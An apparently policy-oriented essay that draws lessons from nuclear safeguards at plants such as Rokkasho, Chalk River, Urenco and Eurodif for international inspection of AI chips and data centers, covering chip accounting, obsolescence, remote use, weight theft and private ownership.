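The IAEA knew before the Rokkasho plant was built that accounting wouldn't be enough, and began work on the plant's safeguards in 1987. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes the result. Shirley Johnson led the project at the IAEA.

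Inspectors first checked the building, comparing pipes and tanks with the drawings before workers sealed the radioactive areas. They also recorded the layout with a laser scanner so that they could look for changes later. They judged that slightly fewer than 100 of the plant's hundreds of tanks mattered for safeguards, and watched the operator calibrate the most important ones three times. During tests, air bubbles collected under metal sleeves in the tank where the plant first measures dissolved fuel, which made the pressure readings wrong. The operator had to cut the sleeves away at great cost.

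More than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems then track the material through the plant. Some pair a camera with a neutron detector, so an operator who covers the camera still has to evade the detector. Inspectors check the plutonium in the process about every ten days and can visit at short notice. They analyze samples in an on-site laboratory that the IAEA and Japan have run together since 2005, according to Japan's nuclear regulator, the NRA.

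These measures give inspectors other ways to notice a diversion, although the plutonium measurements are still too imprecise to detect the loss of 8 kg. Someone who removed plutonium would also have to use an unexpected pipe, change the level in a tank or pass a camera. The IAEA has taken a similar approach at older Japanese plants. Richet (2014) explains in *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1* that the agency added near-real-time accounting at four large plants because standard accounting couldn't give enough confidence there.

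The system was expensive. The IAEA used some of the operator's instruments to save money and space, but then had to pay for ways to prove that nobody had altered their readings. Ehinger and Johnson recommend that the operator, the state and the inspectors each have their own instruments where possible. They also recommend that inspectors withhold their measurements until the operator has declared its own, so that the operator can't adjust its declaration to match.

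Japan has not yet shown that the system works in commercial operation. It has repeatedly postponed the plant's completion, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

### Plants that nobody could do without

Oversight can also fail when so much depends on one plant that a regulator can't risk closing it. The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made the plutonium cores, or pits, for American nuclear warheads. In June 1989 the FBI raided it to look for evidence of environmental crimes, and later that year the Energy Department suspended plutonium work there because of safety problems. Production never resumed, and the United States made no more pits for its stockpile until 2007, when Los Alamos began to make a few.

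The Cold War was ending and the United States already had thousands of warheads and pits, so it could manage without Rocky Flats during the 18-year gap. That is partly why the government could enforce its rules at the plant.

Canada could not so easily do without its research reactor at Chalk River, one of the main sources of molybdenum-99. This isotope decays into technetium-99m, which doctors use in about 80 percent of nuclear medicine scans. Hospitals can't stockpile molybdenum-99 because half of it decays every 66 hours.

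In late 2007 Canada's nuclear regulator kept the reactor closed because the operator had not connected two cooling pumps to an emergency power supply. Hospitals began to postpone scans. Within a month, Parliament passed an emergency law that let the reactor restart without the regulator's approval, and in January 2008 the government removed the regulator's president from her post.

The reactor began leaking in May 2009 and stayed closed for 15 months. For about six of those months, a large Dutch reactor was also closed for repairs. The two reactors together normally made more than half of the world's molybdenum-99, so hospitals in many countries had to delay scans or use other methods. A Polish reactor started making the isotope in early 2010, but it couldn't make enough to replace both.

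Five reactors in five countries made nearly all the world's supply, but spreading production across borders didn't prevent the shortage. All five were more than 40 years old, and the others had too little spare capacity to make up for a closure. Compute is less vulnerable to the loss of one site, since Colossus 2 has only about 4 percent of the world's total. But an individual developer may have most of its chips in one place, and a regulator who wanted to close that site could face the same kind of pressure as Canada's nuclear regulator did.

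### Shared ownership at Urenco and Eurodif

Two European companies tested whether several countries could own sensitive nuclear plants together. Both enriched uranium, a process that can make either reactor fuel or bomb material.

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together, and their company, Urenco, built plants in all three countries. The governments supervise it through a committee that must agree unanimously on important decisions. West Germany got an enrichment plant on its territory without sole control of the technology, which made the plant easier for its neighbors to accept. Neither Germany nor the Netherlands has used its plant to make weapons, but joint control is only part of the explanation, because both countries also accepted IAEA inspections and promised not to build nuclear weapons.

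Urenco failed to keep its technology secret. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors, copied centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers. Pakistan used them to make highly enriched uranium for bombs, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Urenco's shared ownership could restrain its owners, but not other countries that acquired the designs.

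Under Eurodif, by contrast, France hosted the only enrichment plant and controlled the technology, while other countries invested in return for a share of the enriched uranium. This protected the technology better but left the investors dependent on France. Iran bought an indirect 10 percent share in the 1970s and lent $1 billion for the plant. After the 1979 revolution, Iran stopped its payments and tried to get its money back. When it later asked for uranium, France refused. The two countries settled in 1991, but Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant. Iranian officials have cited this as a reason for Iran to enrich its own uranium.

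Glaser (2009), in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, traces renewed interest in shared plants to the fear that more countries would acquire enrichment and reprocessing technology. In June 2004, IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei appointed a group of experts to study the idea, and the IAEA published their report as *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005). An IAEA summary presents Urenco as a model for jointly owned plants and Eurodif as a model for arrangements in which countries pay in advance for a share of the output. But the experts saw little commercial need for new shared plants, because they thought the existing market, perhaps with some added guarantees, gave countries a largely reliable supply of fuel.

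The IAEA created a uranium reserve for countries that lose their normal supply. Since 2019, it has stored the uranium at the plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan, from which Americans removed bomb material in 1994. The reserve holds enough to fuel one large power reactor, so it can help a country through a dispute with its supplier but not replace the supplier.

### How chips differ from plutonium

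#### Inspectors can count chips

Plutonium in a reprocessing plant is a liquid or powder that inspectors have to measure, with a built-in error of 1 percent. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, more like the fuel assemblies at a reactor, which inspectors can seal and can count without that measurement error.

Inspectors who measure what chips have done face the same accounting problem as inspectors at large nuclear plants. A small percentage of a very large total can exceed the amount that matters, as with the unexplained 1 percent of chip time at a site the size of Colossus 2. A cheater can also divert chip time slowly, by saving a partly trained model and resuming training later, much as a thief could collect plutonium a little at a time.

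Chip time may be easier to measure precisely, though. Much of the measurement error at a reprocessing plant comes from radioactive liquids that nobody can approach and powder stuck in equipment. Computers already keep detailed records of their work, so the main difficulty is checking that the records are complete and that nobody has falsified them. As at Rokkasho, inspectors could use several independent kinds of evidence and require the operator to declare its figures before seeing the inspectors' figures.

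#### Chips go out of date

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so if someone hid enough of it for a bomb in 1990, it is still enough today. A hidden stock of chips, however, quickly becomes a smaller share of the world's AI compute. A hundred thousand H100-equivalents are about 0.27 percent of the total now, but will be 0.015 percent in three years if the total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year.

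Those old chips could still become more dangerous. If training methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, the hidden chips will be able to do in three years what would take 27 times as many today. Old chips therefore matter more if the danger comes from reaching a fixed level of ability than if it comes from having more computing than rivals. Inspectors can keep using 8 kg as their limit for plutonium because the physics of a bomb doesn't change, but they would have to keep revising any limit for chips.

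Because chips become obsolete, closing a computing site would also have a less lasting benefit than emptying a plutonium store. The emptied store stays safe, but chip factories produce a larger supply every year, so authorities would have to keep directing new chips to approved sites. Frequent chip replacement would also give inspectors repeated chances to improve their equipment, whereas at Tokai they found it nearly impossible to install data cables in a finished plant.

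#### People can use chips from a distance

A company that moves its chips to an approved data center can keep using them over a network, whereas a Russian institute that sent away its uranium could no longer use it. Consolidating chips should therefore meet less resistance from users. However, guards at the data center can't stop a remote customer from using rented chips for a forbidden purpose.

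Countries that use chips remotely are in a similar position to Eurodif's investors. A government that paid for a share of a Texas data center could use it without hosting the chips, but the US government could cut off its access in a dispute. A contract wouldn't remove that risk, as Iran learned with Eurodif in France, but a second data center in another country would reduce it.

#### Thieves can copy a model

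Unlike stealing plutonium, copying a model's weights doesn't leave the owner with less, so accounting based on inputs, outputs and stock can't reveal the theft. Recovering a stolen copy also doesn't prove that there are no others.

Stealing model weights is more like Khan's theft of centrifuge designs than like the theft of plutonium. No uranium was missing from Urenco's plants, so inspectors could not have detected the theft by weighing it. Keeping the most dangerous model weights at fewer sites would still help, but only until they were first stolen.

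#### Private companies own most of the chips

Governments own most weapons-usable nuclear material, while private companies own most AI chips. Private ownership doesn't prevent international inspection, because the IAEA makes its agreements with governments, which then require companies to cooperate. At Rokkasho, for example, the company that owns the plant, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, bore the largest share of the cost and effort of safeguards.

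In 2004 Brazil covered large parts of the equipment at its Resende enrichment plant to hide it from IAEA inspectors, citing commercial secrecy. Brazil and the IAEA reached an agreement later that year. An AI developer could make the same objection with more force, because companies have more to hide from competitors.

Companies will also resist stopping work for inspections. A reprocessing plant has to stop for about a week for a full inventory. Based on the figures in the Carnegie model, closing a full 100-megawatt data center for a week would delay about $45 million in revenue. The dispute at Tokai shows that an operator may refuse costly checks even when the IAEA has good grounds for them. Inspectors would therefore need a clear legal right to demand such checks, and methods that let the chips keep running.

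#### Chips give off no radiation

Plutonium and uranium give off radiation that detectors can pick up at a door or border, although shielding can hide it. They also leave traces. In 2003 IAEA inspectors found particles of enriched uranium in a Tehran workshop that Iran had renovated before letting them take samples.

Chips leave no such traces. A running cluster gives off heat, but a chip in a box looks like any other electronics. If the operator deletes the records of a forbidden training run, an inspector who arrives a year later may find no sign of it in the hardware.

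Seals, cameras and records matter more for chips than for plutonium. Nuclear inspectors who lose track of a container can often open it and measure the contents. If monitoring of a data center lapsed, inspectors could recount the chips but might never learn what they had computed in the meantime.
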